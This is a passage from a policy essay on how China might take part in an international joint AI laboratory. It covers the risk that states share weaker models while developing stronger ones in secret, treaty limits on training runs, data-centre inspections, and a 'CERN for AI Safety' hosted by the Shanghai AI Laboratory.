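Beijing could commit the Shanghai AI Laboratory and China Telecom's model team, announce that China had joined, and let DeepSeek and Alibaba continue as before. It could do this in good faith, because state-run laboratories are the ones it can lawfully order to join. The arrangement would fit well with WAICO's promise to avoid unnecessary restrictions.

Goldstein and Salib point out that if two countries merely promise to share their best models, either could share a worse one and develop a better one in secret. They propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world, so that neither side gains by working outside it. But that works only if the strongest teams join. If OpenAI merged with a Chinese state institute, China would get access to American research while the best Chinese researchers stayed outside and competed with the joint laboratory.

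Foreign partners could at least detect the simplest form of this. Chinese companies sell their models to the public, so anyone can compare them with what the state institute contributes, and the private models are currently clearly better on general tasks. A model that Alibaba had not released would be much harder to detect.

A treaty could reduce the problem by naming the companies that must take part, or by applying its limit on large training runs to every laboratory in a member country. The second approach suits Beijing's powers better because it requires a ban rather than a transfer of ownership. Foreign partners would still need a way to inspect Chinese data centres, and China would presumably demand the same access to American ones.

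The state institutes' lag matters much less in a project that leaves commercial development alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* mentions a "CERN for AI Safety" that would study how to understand and control AI systems. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already has a large safety programme and could experiment on published models from Alibaba or Moonshot. Beijing could commit the laboratory to that work without asking any private shareholder.
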